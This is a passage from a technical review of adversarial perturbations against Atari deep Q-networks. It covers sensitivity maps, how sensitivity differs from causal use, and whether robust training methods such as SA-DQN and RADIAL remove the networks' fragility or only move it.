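Blanking pixel B halves the highest Q-value but doesn't change the order of the moves, so $K$ is zero. $K$ is also zero for pixel A, although blanking it almost causes a flip. The advantage of this strictness is that a swap between near-duplicate moves, such as "right" and "right with fire", adds almost nothing to the map.

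But blanking a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so $K$ is zero there even if the network would react strongly to a bright dot. A map of $K$ therefore can't reveal the network's weakness to the fake ball in Pong if the ball appears on a black background.

Korkmaz also tried a map that compares the softmax shares before and after blanking, which registers changes too small to flip a move:

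$$H(i,j) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi\big(a \mid Z_{i,j}(s)\big)$$

These maps were almost perfectly uniform in all four games tested, probably because of the formula. Even a pixel with no effect gets a value equal to the entropy of the original shares, and this constant can easily be much larger than the differences between pixels.

### The main shared direction of the slopes

In 2024, Korkmaz used slopes instead of blanked pixels. For each frame $s_i$, let $g_i$ be the list of slopes from which the fast gradient sign method starts. It gives the direction in which a small change weakens the network's preference for its current move fastest. The main shared direction is the pattern $G_S$ of length 1 that lines up best with these lists over a whole set of $n$ frames $S$:

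$$G_S = \arg\max_{\lVert z\rVert_2 = 1}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle z, g_i\rangle^2$$

The pattern is also the leading eigenvector of the matrix $L(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}$, which makes it easy to compute. It has one number for each input, so it can be drawn as a picture.

Squaring prevents opposite slopes from cancelling. If a screen has two pixels, with slopes (3, 1) on one frame and (−3, 1) on another, the average is (0, 1), which would suggest that only the second pixel matters. The average of the squares is 9 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so the main direction is (1, 0). Tekgul and Marchal built their fixed patterns from a plain average, because an attacker needs a pattern that pushes the same way on every frame. Korkmaz's method also finds pixels that matter on many frames but push in different ways.

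To compare two sets of frames, Korkmaz takes the main direction of one set, $S'$, and measures how well it does on the other:

$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{G_{S'}^{\top} L(S)\, G_{S'}}{G_S^{\top} L(S)\, G_S}$$

The denominator is the highest score any direction can reach on $S$, so the result lies between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, a second run whose main direction is (0.8, 0.6) would give (0.64 × 9 + 0.36 × 1) / 9 = 0.68.

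A value near 1 means the direction from one run works about as well on the other run. It doesn't prove the two directions are the same, because a network equally sensitive in all directions would always score 1.

### Where the sensitive pixels lie

The table combines the results of both methods for networks with ordinary training. The third column shows how widely the blanking map spreads by giving the number of equally sensitive pixels, out of the frame's 7,056, that would produce the same spread. This number is calculated from Korkmaz's sparsity figures. The last three columns give Λ between an unaltered run and a second run, which was either also unaltered or had every frame changed in the stated way.

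| Game | Area singled out by the blanking map | Equivalent number of pixels | Λ, unaltered | Λ, brightness and contrast | Λ, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Where the player moves | 2,887 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| BankHeist | The fuel gauge, among others | 1,475 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| RoadRunner | Rows the player can't reach | 1,099 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Pong | (none named) | 2,480 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

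The BankHeist result is the clearest case of a sensitive area that is relevant to reward. The fuel gauge takes up about 5 by 3 pixels. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out, so a good player should watch the gauge.

In Pong, the main shared direction is strongest in the strip where the agent's own paddle moves up and down. Its values have one sign at the centre of the strip and the opposite sign along its edge. The choice of sign is arbitrary, because the formula scores a pattern and its negative equally. The paddle's position determines whether the agent returns the ball, so this is also a reasonable place for a Pong player to be sensitive.

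RoadRunner looks like the opposite case. The network is most vulnerable in an area the player can't visit, which Korkmaz calls intriguing. But an area can matter without being reachable. In Breakout, the paddle never reaches the bricks, yet hitting them is the only source of reward. The fuel gauge in BankHeist is also out of the car's reach. Korkmaz doesn't say what the RoadRunner rows display, so we can't tell whether they contain something relevant, something merely correlated with reward, or nothing useful.

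Agreement between runs is equally mixed. In Freeway, two runs of the same network have nearly identical main directions. In Pong, the main direction from one run captures only half as much of the other run's squared slope as the best direction for that other run does. Korkmaz attributes such differences to randomness in the game. Squaring the slopes may add to them, since a few frames with very steep slopes can dominate the result.

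A score of 0.49 is still far above chance. If the main direction accounts for just 1 per cent of the total squared slope, a random direction would score about 0.004. In Korkmaz's earlier experiments, a direction from a single Pong frame was enough to make the network lose every point, so a fixed pattern can do great damage even though the main direction varies from run to run.

The drop after rotation is hard to interpret because rotating the picture moves every object to different pixels, so even a network sensitive to exactly the same objects would get a low score. Changing brightness and contrast leaves every object in place, so the fall from 0.49 to 0.17 in Pong is more informative. However, the network may play differently on the altered frames and so reach different game positions.

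Both methods are also biased towards things that stay in one place. A Pong ball crosses the whole court, so even a network that tracked it perfectly would be sensitive to different pixels on every frame, and the map would spread that sensitivity over thousands of them. The paddle's strip, a gauge or a score display stands out because it is always in the same place. So if the ball doesn't appear in the main direction in Pong, that isn't evidence that the network ignores it.

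### Sensitivity and causal use

Even if the map picked out the right objects, it would measure sensitivity, whereas the debate is about causal use. Sensitivity is the change in a Q-value when some pixels change and the rest stay the same. Causal use is the change when something in the game changes and the console redraws the screen to match.

If $g$ is the state of the game and $F$ is the process that draws it, the network receives $s = F(g)$. Moving the ball changes $g$ to $g'$, and for a small change in the picture the effect on a Q-value is roughly

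$$\Delta Q(a) \;\approx\; \sum_i \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s_i}\,\big[F(g')_i - F(g)_i\big]$$

The slopes describe the network's sensitivity to each pixel, while the brackets show how the game can change the screen. A background pixel with a slope of 0.5 does not shift the Q-value in ordinary play if its brightness never changes. A pixel with a slope of only 0.1 shifts the Q-value by 0.06 when the ball brightens it by 0.6. An attacker can change either pixel and will prefer the first because its slope is larger. The pixels that make a network easy to attack may therefore not affect how it normally chooses its moves.

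Blanking a pixel can produce a screen that the game can't draw, such as a paddle with a one-pixel hole in it. A strong reaction to the hole may only reflect how odd the image is. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) uses a gentler edit, blurring a small patch of the screen. Blurring the ball makes its position less certain without deleting it. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) ranks whole objects instead of single pixels, and shows that this explains a double DQN playing Ms. Pac-Man much more clearly. Painting out an object comes closer to a screen the game might draw, though the result can still be unfamiliar to the network.

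A sensitivity map also doesn't show why a region matters. A network that is sensitive around the fuel gauge may be using the fuel level, or it may be reacting to any bright patch there. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent in Pong, the networks' performance collapsed. This couldn't be predicted from the maps because they didn't show what the networks used the opponent's paddle for.

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) mapped the slopes for several games and found steep ones at the score display. They concluded that DQNs base their value estimates partly on those pixels. They thought this might explain why the best networks stopped at about 450 points in Breakout, out of a possible 896. Clearing the first screen of bricks brings 448 points, and the second screen differs only in the score on display. They suggested training a network without the score pixels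 to investigate further, but didn't do so.

### Testing the maps by changing the game

Importance maps like these are usually called saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers on game-playing networks and found 46 claims about behaviour based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the network was doing. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

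Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, like those people make after watching saliency maps. They trained networks with A2C, not DQN, on Breakout and Amidar, and used editable versions of both games so they could change the game state and let the program redraw the screen. They drew each map in three ways, using gradients, blurred patches or masked objects.

A well-known strategy in Breakout is to dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball above them. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at it. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, or mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle, the highlighting didn't follow the tunnel as it should have if the network were aiming at it. The highlighting depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen. This refutes the inference from the maps, although the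 experiment measured only the highlighting and not where the network then sent the ball.

In Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. To test whether the network used the score as a guide, Atrey and colleagues reset it to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The network collected different amounts of reward under each change, usually because it died early, but the highlighting on the score changed over time in nearly the same way. Across all three kinds of saliency map, the correlation between the change in highlighting and the change in reward never exceeded 0.29.

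In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed to be more salient. Over 1,000 frames, the blurred-patch maps showed a weak link between an enemy's distance and its saliency, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, and the other two methods showed a weaker one. Moving an enemy closer or further away had no consistent effect on its saliency under any method.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but can't explain behaviour by themselves. However, the score experiment partly supports the map. The map correctly showed that the display influenced the network, since tampering with it hurt the network's play even though the digits have no effect on the enemies or the grid. But the map didn't show how much each change would hurt. The experiment is also good evidence of a visible shortcut. Amidar runs the same way every time, so the network could use the score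 to track how far it had got along a familiar route.

It is still unclear whether DQNs do the same in Breakout, as Zahavy and colleagues thought. Recolouring the score display made no measurable difference to Beylier and colleagues' DQNs, but a recoloured number is still legible, so the proper test would be to change the number itself.

### Maps that did predict behaviour

The same experiments by Beylier and colleagues show that maps can be more reliable when researchers add them up by object and check them against play. In Breakout, both the maps and the recolouring test showed that the DQNs relied on the bricks. They also trained DQNs with different amounts of stored experience, from 100 past steps to a million. With small memories, the bricks' share of the map total fell from about 60 to about 25 per cent, and the networks coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for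 QR-DQN.

In a version of Pong with two balls, one of which had no effect on the reward, the map showed that A2C networks still gave some attention to the useless ball. In a separate test where they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the useless one, so the map had revealed a real dependence on it.

Beylier and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the pixels, layer by layer. In their own versions of Pong, this method assigned most of the total to the balls, paddles and scores, while maps based on gradients, averaged gradients and blurred patches assigned more than 60 per cent to the background. They treat the difference as noise and as a reason to prefer their main method, and they may be right if the aim is to explain how the network plays. But a network that can be misled by a faint pattern across the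 background is sensitive to the background, and a method that leaves this out understates the network's vulnerability.

### An experiment that would answer the question

The closest existing test of a Q-network is the Amidar experiment by Witty and colleagues, who checked value estimates against actual reward. They filled in segments, moved the player, removed enemies, shifted one enemy along its path and added a new segment. But they compared only the value of the whole state, which can be wrong even when the network ranks the moves correctly. They also didn't connect the changes to a map of sensitive pixels.

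Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, studied how a DQN variant built to be easier to inspect chooses its moves. Its reconstructed images suggested that it memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man next to a route the network followed in training. The network went past the pellet and made its usual moves. In Space Invaders, they turned the triangular formation of ships upside down, and the network kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. These are a few hand-made cases without scores, but they show a failure that sensitivity maps are badly suited to finding, because the network hardly reacted to a pellet that was worth points.

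A fuller experiment on a Pong DQN could combine these approaches:

1. Save many positions from ordinary play, including some where a faint perturbation flips the move.
2. Change one variable in the console's memory, such as the ball's height, the opponent's height or the score. Let the game redraw the screen until all four stacked frames show the change.
3. Record how the differences between the network's Q-values change.
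4. From each changed position, force every possible move in turn, let a competent player finish the point, and average the discounted reward. This gives the true differences between the moves.
5. Compare the two sets of differences, and check whether the variables that shift the Q-values are those drawn at the sensitive pixels.

The competent player in step 4 should read the positions from the game's memory and not be the DQN itself. If the DQN uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball, moving that paddle makes the DQN play worse, which changes its future reward. Using the DQN as the player would therefore make a shortcut look like a genuine cause.

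If a network's Q-values depend on the game's causal structure, they should respond to changes in the ball about as much as the true values do, and hardly at all to changes in the score. Unfamiliar images remain a problem, as they do in every test that separates the ball from the opponent. The experimenter could reduce this problem by using Witty and colleagues' distance measure to exclude positions that produce hidden-layer activity unlike any from training.

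This would establish what the network uses in ordinary play, but not how an invisible perturbation interferes with it. Finding that out requires changing activations inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates a suitable method, activation patching, with a network that classifies sounds. The experimenter saves an internal activation while the network processes a recording of a vacuum cleaner, then inserts it while the network processes another recording. If the network's answer changes to "vacuum cleaner", that activation drives the answer.

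In the DQN, the experimenter would first find the hidden units that respond when the ball moves, then copy only those units' activity from a perturbed frame into the network's run on the clean frame. If the chosen action changes, the perturbation works by disrupting the network's representation of the ball, which favours a non-smooth function over a separate brittle feature as the explanation. If the change comes through other units, the experimenter would need to check what those units do in ordinary play. Units that predict reward independently of the visible objects would support Korkmaz's view, while units that are normally silent would point to a blind spot.

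Patching has its own assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in this kind of research, lists three: that the chosen parts cover every route by which the cause acts, that the patch doesn't switch on a dormant route, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest. The first could easily fail in a DQN. If Gorton and Lewis are right that networks store features in overlapping directions, the units that respond to the ball also help represent other features, so copying them would copy information about those features too.

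## Whether robust training removes the sensitivity or moves it

Several groups have tried to remove the sensitivity through training, though nobody seems to have tried activation patching on a perturbed DQN. Robust training adds a penalty when a small change to a frame could alter the network's output. If an ordinary DQN plays well partly because it uses brittle features, a network that can't use them should score lower. Smoothing the Q-values shouldn't reduce the score if the fragility comes only from Q-values that change too steeply around the training frames.

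A full score by a robustly trained network would prove that the game doesn't require brittle features, but an ordinary network could still rely on them, because nothing in its training discourages their use. In papers from 2021 to 2024, Korkmaz argues that robust training moves the sensitivity to other patterns rather than removing it.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe the problem formally. They start from an ordinary Markov decision process with transition probabilities $p$, and add a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$. The set contains every observation that an attacker may substitute for $s$. In their Atari experiments, it contains all frames that differ from the true one by at most 1/255 at any pixel. An attacker is a function ν that picks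 an observation from this set. The player responds to the altered observation, but the game continues from the true state:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t)$$

An ordinary decision process always has a strategy that is best from every state, and this strategy never needs to choose at random. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state game in which both facts fail when an attacker can change which state the player sees. Without an attacker, the best strategy takes one move in the first state and the other move in the remaining two. If an attacker makes the first state look like the second, and the others look like the first, a player using this strategy always makes the wrong move and earns nothing. A player who moves at random still earns something. No strategy is best from every state under attack, because protecting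 one state lowers the value of another.

They also prove a limit on the damage. Let $V_\pi$ be the value of a strategy without an attacker and $\tilde V_\pi$ its value under the worst one. Then

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

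where $D_{TV}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the move probabilities change. A DQN plays one move with certainty, so $D_{TV}$ is 0 if the greedy action survives the perturbation and 1 if it flips. With γ at 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, α is about 19,800, while the discounted reward can never exceed 100. For a DQN, the theorem therefore guarantees something only if no permitted perturbation flips a move in any state. It is still a reason to train against flips.

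### The SA-DQN penalty

Zhang and colleagues' method for DQNs, called SA-DQN, adds this penalty to the usual prediction error:

$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\ne a^*(s)} Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*(s)),\;-c\Big\}$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $a^*(s)$ is the greedy action on the unaltered frame. The penalty treats it as the correct move.
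- The difference between the two Q-values is a rival's lead over that move on an altered frame $\hat s$. A positive lead means the perturbation has flipped the move.
- The inner maximum picks the strongest rival, and the maximum over $B(s)$ picks the most damaging permitted frame.
- The constant $-c$ is a floor. Once the greedy action leads by $c$ even on the worst frame, a larger lead reduces the penalty no further.

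Suppose the Q-values are 1.00 for "up" and 0.90 for "stay" on the original frame, but 0.92 and 0.97 on the worst permitted frame. "Stay" then leads by 0.05, which is added to the penalty. If $c$ is also 0.05, training keeps raising "up" relative to "stay" until "up" leads by 0.05 on the worst frame.

Finding the exact worst perturbed frame is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues tried two approximations. One takes repeated gradient steps, as an attacker would, and may miss a worse frame. The other, convex relaxation, computes an upper bound on how much any other action's Q-value could exceed the chosen action's under a permitted perturbation, and training lowers this bound. If the bound is below zero for a frame, no permitted perturbation of that frame can change the action. The action certification rate is the share of actions with this guarantee.

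The penalty depends only on the order of the moves, not on whether the Q-values are accurate. A network can reduce it by making the Q-values less sensitive to the pixels, or by exaggerating the best move's lead over the others. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) cites an earlier workshop paper that found inaccurate and inconsistent Q-values for moves other than the best one in robustly trained networks. Exaggerated leads would produce these errors. They do no harm while the network plays its first choice, but they make the other Q-values poorer estimates of the reward those moves would bring.

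### Scores with and without an attack

Simply training on attacked frames does not make a DQN robust. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half the frames during training, the resulting DQN scored 10.1 in Pong without an attack and −21 with one. In RoadRunner, the scores were about 22,900 without an attack and 14 with one.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced another penalty method, RADIAL. It calculates a lower limit $\underline Q$ and an upper limit $\overline Q$ for each Q-value over all permitted frames, and penalises overlap between the range of the move taken, $a$, and the range of every worse move $y$:

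$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_y D(y)\,\max\big(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 D(y)\big)\Big],\qquad D(y)=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)$$

The factor $D(y)$ makes the penalty small when two actions have nearly equal Q-values. A possible swap between "right" and "right with fire" therefore adds much less to the penalty than a possible swap between a good move and a terrible one. SA-DQN has no such weighting.

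The table gives Oikarinen and colleagues' results under a ten-step gradient attack on every frame. Each score is an average over 20 games, and both robust methods used a perturbation limit of 1/255 in training.

| Game | Training | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Moves certified at 1/255 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 | 0 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 100 |
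| Pong | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4 |
| Freeway | Ordinary | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 100 |
| Freeway | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.8 |
| BankHeist | Ordinary | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 97.6 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 98.1 |
| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
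| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 60.2 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 99.4 |

Robust training prevents nearly all the damage from perturbations of the size used in training and raises the size needed to ruin the network's play, but it doesn't make the network immune. In Pong, SA-DQN still wins every point at a perturbation size of 3/255 and loses nearly every point at 5/255.

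The attack in the table may also be too weak. RADIAL's Freeway score rises slightly under attack, and Oikarinen and colleagues take such increases as a sign that an attack that only changes moves is a poor test. They therefore propose a harsher measure, the agent's score when at each step it plays the move with the lowest Q-value among those the calculated limits can't rule out. At 1/255 in RoadRunner, RADIAL still scores 45,770 on this measure, but SA-DQN drops from 44,300 under the gradient attack to 0. The true worst case for SA-DQN may lie between those two numbers, since the limits can include moves that no real perturbation would produce.

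*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested its learned attacker on both kinds of robustly trained network and confirmed that they are much harder to attack than ordinary networks. It also notes that the robust networks play simpler versions of the usual Atari environments.

Li, Zhang and colleagues' method, which penalises the largest prediction errors near each frame, also works at 1/255.

### What the cost of robustness shows

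RADIAL's scores without an attack range from 2 per cent below the ordinary DQN's to about 3 per cent above. So in these four games, a network can play as well as an ordinary DQN without depending on patterns that a change of one grey level can reverse. This is a serious problem for any version of the feature view in which brittle features account for part of the measured skill.

Korkmaz's claim that ordinary DQNs learn non-robust features could still be true even if robustly trained networks score just as well, because two networks may reach the same score using different features. For example, two Pong networks could play equally well if one tracked the ball and the other tracked the opponent's paddle. These games also make it hard to detect any loss of performance from robust training. The maximum score in Pong is 21, and Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose these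 four games because they are easy for Q-learning.

In the same experiments, Oikarinen and colleagues also trained an A3C network without robust training. It won every point in Pong at perturbation sizes of 1/255 and 3/255, and in BankHeist it kept 1,103 of its 1,109 points at 1/255. They attribute this partly to the network's max-pooling layers, which pass on only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood and so block many faint changes, and partly to the randomness in A3C's training. A3C networks in earlier studies were much more fragile, so the design of the network probably matters a good deal. The result suggests that a network can learn these games without relying on fragile features.

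In other tasks, robustness has come with lower performance. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, December 2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker on four simulated robots, using methods that adjust action probabilities directly rather than DQNs.

| Robot | Ordinary, no attack | Robust, no attack | Ordinary, worst attack | Robust, worst attack |
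|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training cut the normal score by between 32 and 72 per cent. Li, Lv and colleagues don't attribute this drop to the loss of useful but brittle features. They rely on a theoretical result from the work on Bellman errors. If $B(s)$ contains only perturbations that leave the best move unchanged, then a strategy that is best without an attacker can also be best against the worst attacker. This condition rules out Zhang and colleagues' three-state counterexample, in which the attacker disguises states with different best moves as one another. Under this condition, a high normal score and robustness don't conflict in principle.

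Li, Lv and colleagues attribute the problem to how training searches for a strategy. Training improves a strategy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. A strong attacker during training creates many more of these stopping points, where the strategy is robust but earns little. They prove that this can happen in an example with two states and two moves, where the robust strategy's value exceeds the minimum by less than half as much as the ordinary strategy's does. They then vary the attacker's strength during training, which avoids some of these stopping points and consistently gives better results than always using the strongest attacker.

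A lower score after robust training is therefore weak evidence that brittle features were useful, since the training may have stalled. The training method also affects the score. Zhang and colleagues' penalty raised the normal score of Humanoid, another simulated robot, from about 5,270 to 6,620.

### Flips inside the certified bound

Korkmaz (2021) used the Carlini–Wagner search on SA-DQN networks (with double DQN) in Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, keeping only perturbations that changed the greedy action and altered every pixel by less than 1/255. Korkmaz found such perturbations for these robust networks too, and concluded that the search overcomes the certified defence.

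The certification rates make these flips less surprising. A certificate applies to one network on one frame. In RoadRunner, about 40 per cent of the published SA-DQN network's moves had no certificate, so flipping those moves doesn't contradict any certificate. In BankHeist, 2.4 per cent had none. Freeway is harder to explain because every move there had a certificate. A valid certificate can't fail, so the flips must come from frames or networks that the published rate doesn't cover. Korkmaz trained separate networks and doesn't report their certification rates or the share of frames on which the search succeeded.

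Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" because the training can't provide certificates for data that nobody has checked. Korkmaz's result is a good reason not to read the term as a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a perturbation can change a robust network's chosen action or how many points the agent would lose as a result.

### Lower frequencies and sharper maps

Korkmaz then compared the smallest perturbations for ordinary and robust networks by splitting each into spatial frequencies. A high-frequency pattern alternates between lighter and darker from one pixel to the next, while a low-frequency one changes gradually across the frame. The perturbations for robust networks had more of their energy at low frequencies, which Korkmaz interprets as a shift in sensitivity toward those frequencies.

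The smallest perturbation that succeeds against a robustly trained network may be a broad pattern because training removed the network's sensitivity to fine ones. Suppose an ordinary network is very sensitive to fine patterns and slightly sensitive to broad ones. If robust training removes only the sensitivity to fine patterns, the smallest successful perturbation will be broad, even though the network is no more sensitive to broad patterns than before.

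The maps made by blanking one pixel at a time have the same ambiguity. This table compares their spread, again as an equivalent number of pixels.

| Game | Ordinary training | SA-DQN | Korkmaz's description of the robust network's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 | A regular grid |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 | Includes a patch much like the ordinary network's |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 | A column, where the ordinary map has rows |
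| Pong | 2,480 | 4 | (none given) |

The robust networks' maps are far more concentrated, but the sparsity measure is a ratio, so dividing every value in a map by 100 would not change it. A robust network could have a sharper map because most of its sensitivity has gone. Showing that sensitivity has moved would require finding pixels whose blanking harms the robust network more than the ordinary one, measured in the same units. The grid in Freeway is the best candidate, since an ordinary network's map for that game covers the area where the player moves. Korkmaz suggests that robust training separates a network's weak points from the features that matter for play.

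In BankHeist, Korkmaz says that sensitivity to some features stays the same. The robust network's map has a patch that is much like the ordinary network's patch at the fuel gauge and the same size, but the two lie three pixels apart in one direction and six in the other. If both are the fuel gauge, the two networks must have received frames that were cropped or scaled differently, which is plausible given the different Atari settings that *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports. Comparing the maps pixel by pixel would then make the networks look more different than they are.

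Korkmaz (2024) also found that in RoadRunner and Freeway, the gradient norm varies much more from frame to frame in robust networks than in ordinary ones. Part of this may come from the loss itself. When one action has nearly all of the softmax probability, the gradient of the loss is close to zero however steep the Q-values are, and it rises sharply on frames where another action's Q-value gets close to the highest. A network trained to keep its best action's Q-value well above the others would produce such spikes. Korkmaz also plots standardised values, which makes it hard to tell whether the spikes are high compared with an ordinary network's usual gradients.

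### Brightness, rotation and blur

In 2023, Korkmaz tested image changes that require no knowledge of the network, such as brightening the picture, rotating it a few degrees, shifting it a pixel or two, blurring it, or adding compression artefacts. An ordinary DQN is already very fragile to these changes. In BankHeist, shifting the picture by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985, close to that of always taking the worst move.

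Korkmaz concludes that robust networks are even more fragile than ordinary ones. The main table of results doesn't support this, because Korkmaz kept the settings that had already ruined the ordinary networks' performance. Nearly every figure for BankHeist and Pong lies between 0.88 and 1, whatever the training, which leaves no room to see a difference. The clearest exception contradicts Korkmaz's conclusion. Blurring BankHeist frames had an impact of 0.983 on the ordinary network, 0.985 on RADIAL and only 0.003 on SA-DQN. In Pong, blurring also hurt both robust networks somewhat less than the ordinary one. Blurring removes fine detail, so a network that ignores fine detail should lose less.

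The evidence that the robust network is more fragile comes from a second experiment, in which Korkmaz gradually increased the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. The robust network lost more performance than the ordinary one across a wide range of settings. In the most striking case, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the robust network collapse but hardly affected the ordinary one. These values are evidently in grey levels, so even the smallest exceeds the one-level limit used in training.

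The robust network fails when every pixel changes by the same amount, a change that the ordinary network tolerates. This is the best evidence that sensitivity moves. It also fits the frequency result, since a uniform change has the lowest possible spatial frequency. But it doesn't support the idea that robust networks learn new brittle features from the game. If a game never brightens the whole picture during play, overall brightness can't help to predict reward. The new weakness would then come from a gap in what training covered, which fits the view that Q-values are not smooth away from the training frames.

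### Shared or disjoint directions

Korkmaz's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* concludes that ordinary and robust networks share exactly the same sensitive directions, but Korkmaz's 2024 paper calls the robust networks' directions disjoint from those of ordinary networks.

For the 2022 result, Korkmaz used an ordinary network and a single frame to compute a direction, then added it to every frame that an SA-DQN network received. The table compares the impacts with those on ordinary networks, which come from the elastic-net results for a direction computed from one frame of the same game.

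| Game | Ordinary network | SA-DQN, direction from the same game | SA-DQN, direction from another game | SA-DQN, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.659 | 0.019 |
| BankHeist | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.241 | 0.061 |
| RoadRunner | 0.961 | 0.397 | 0.546 | 0.023 |

In Pong and BankHeist, robust training appears to have given no protection. But the published SA-DQN network for Pong was certified to keep every move the same if no pixel changed by more than 1/255. If Korkmaz's network was equally well certified, no perturbation within that limit could have changed its moves, and the impact would have been 0. In that case, the perturbation must have changed some pixels by more than 1/255.

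In the 2022 experiment, Korkmaz fixed the Euclidean length of the perturbation and not the largest change to a pixel. The elastic-net search can therefore concentrate that length in a few large changes, which SA-DQN's training never covers. The result shows that robust training against faint changes across the whole image doesn't protect against larger changes in a few places, but it doesn't show that the networks still share a weakness to the faint changes.

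Korkmaz bases the word "disjoint" in the 2024 paper on different evidence, a comparison by eye of pictures showing the main shared direction of the slopes for each network. Korkmaz's measure of agreement, Λ, could have quantified the comparison, but the paper reports it only for ordinary and altered frames, not between ordinary and robust networks.

The pictures could be completely separate and still be consistent with the 2022 result. Suppose a robust network's average squared slope is 9 at one pixel and 4 at another, and the two slopes are uncorrelated. The robust network's main direction then includes only the first pixel. If an ordinary network's main direction includes only the second, the pictures don't overlap. But the ordinary network's direction still achieves 4/9 of the highest possible score on the robust network, so Λ is 0.44, and a large enough push along that direction could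 ruin the robust network's play.

The different measures can explain the contradiction if both conclusions are weakened. Some directions that harm ordinary networks also harm robust ones when the perturbation is large enough, but the two kinds of network may be most sensitive to different directions. Researchers could settle most of what remains by measuring Λ between ordinary and robust networks that receive identically prepared frames, and by repeating the 2022 transfer experiment with the change to each pixel limited to 1/255.

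### Whether newer methods have the same faults

Korkmaz's maps and transfer tests cover only SA-DQN. The 2023 tests of natural changes also cover RADIAL, but none of these tests include Li, Zhang and colleagues' method. That method also trains against small changes to each pixel, so nothing in its training would prevent a weakness to brightness changes or rotation, but whether it has one is a guess until someone runs the tests. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in RADIAL's training and suggest extending the penalty to changes in brightness and contrast.

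Penalties also work poorly where a small perturbation can make one real state look like another. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), by Sun and Zheng, reports that RADIAL and similar methods failed to learn a reasonable strategy in a simple navigation task. This is probably because neighbouring positions can require different moves, while the penalty rewards choosing the same move in both. Sun and Zheng also found that in Atari games, RADIAL did well against small perturbations but failed against large ones.

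Their own method changes how the player uses its Q-values. It keeps a set $M$ of true states that are consistent with everything seen so far, and picks the move whose worst Q-value over the plausible states is highest:

$$\pi(\tilde s)=\arg\max_a\;\min_{m\,\in\, M\cap B(\tilde s)} Q(m,a)$$

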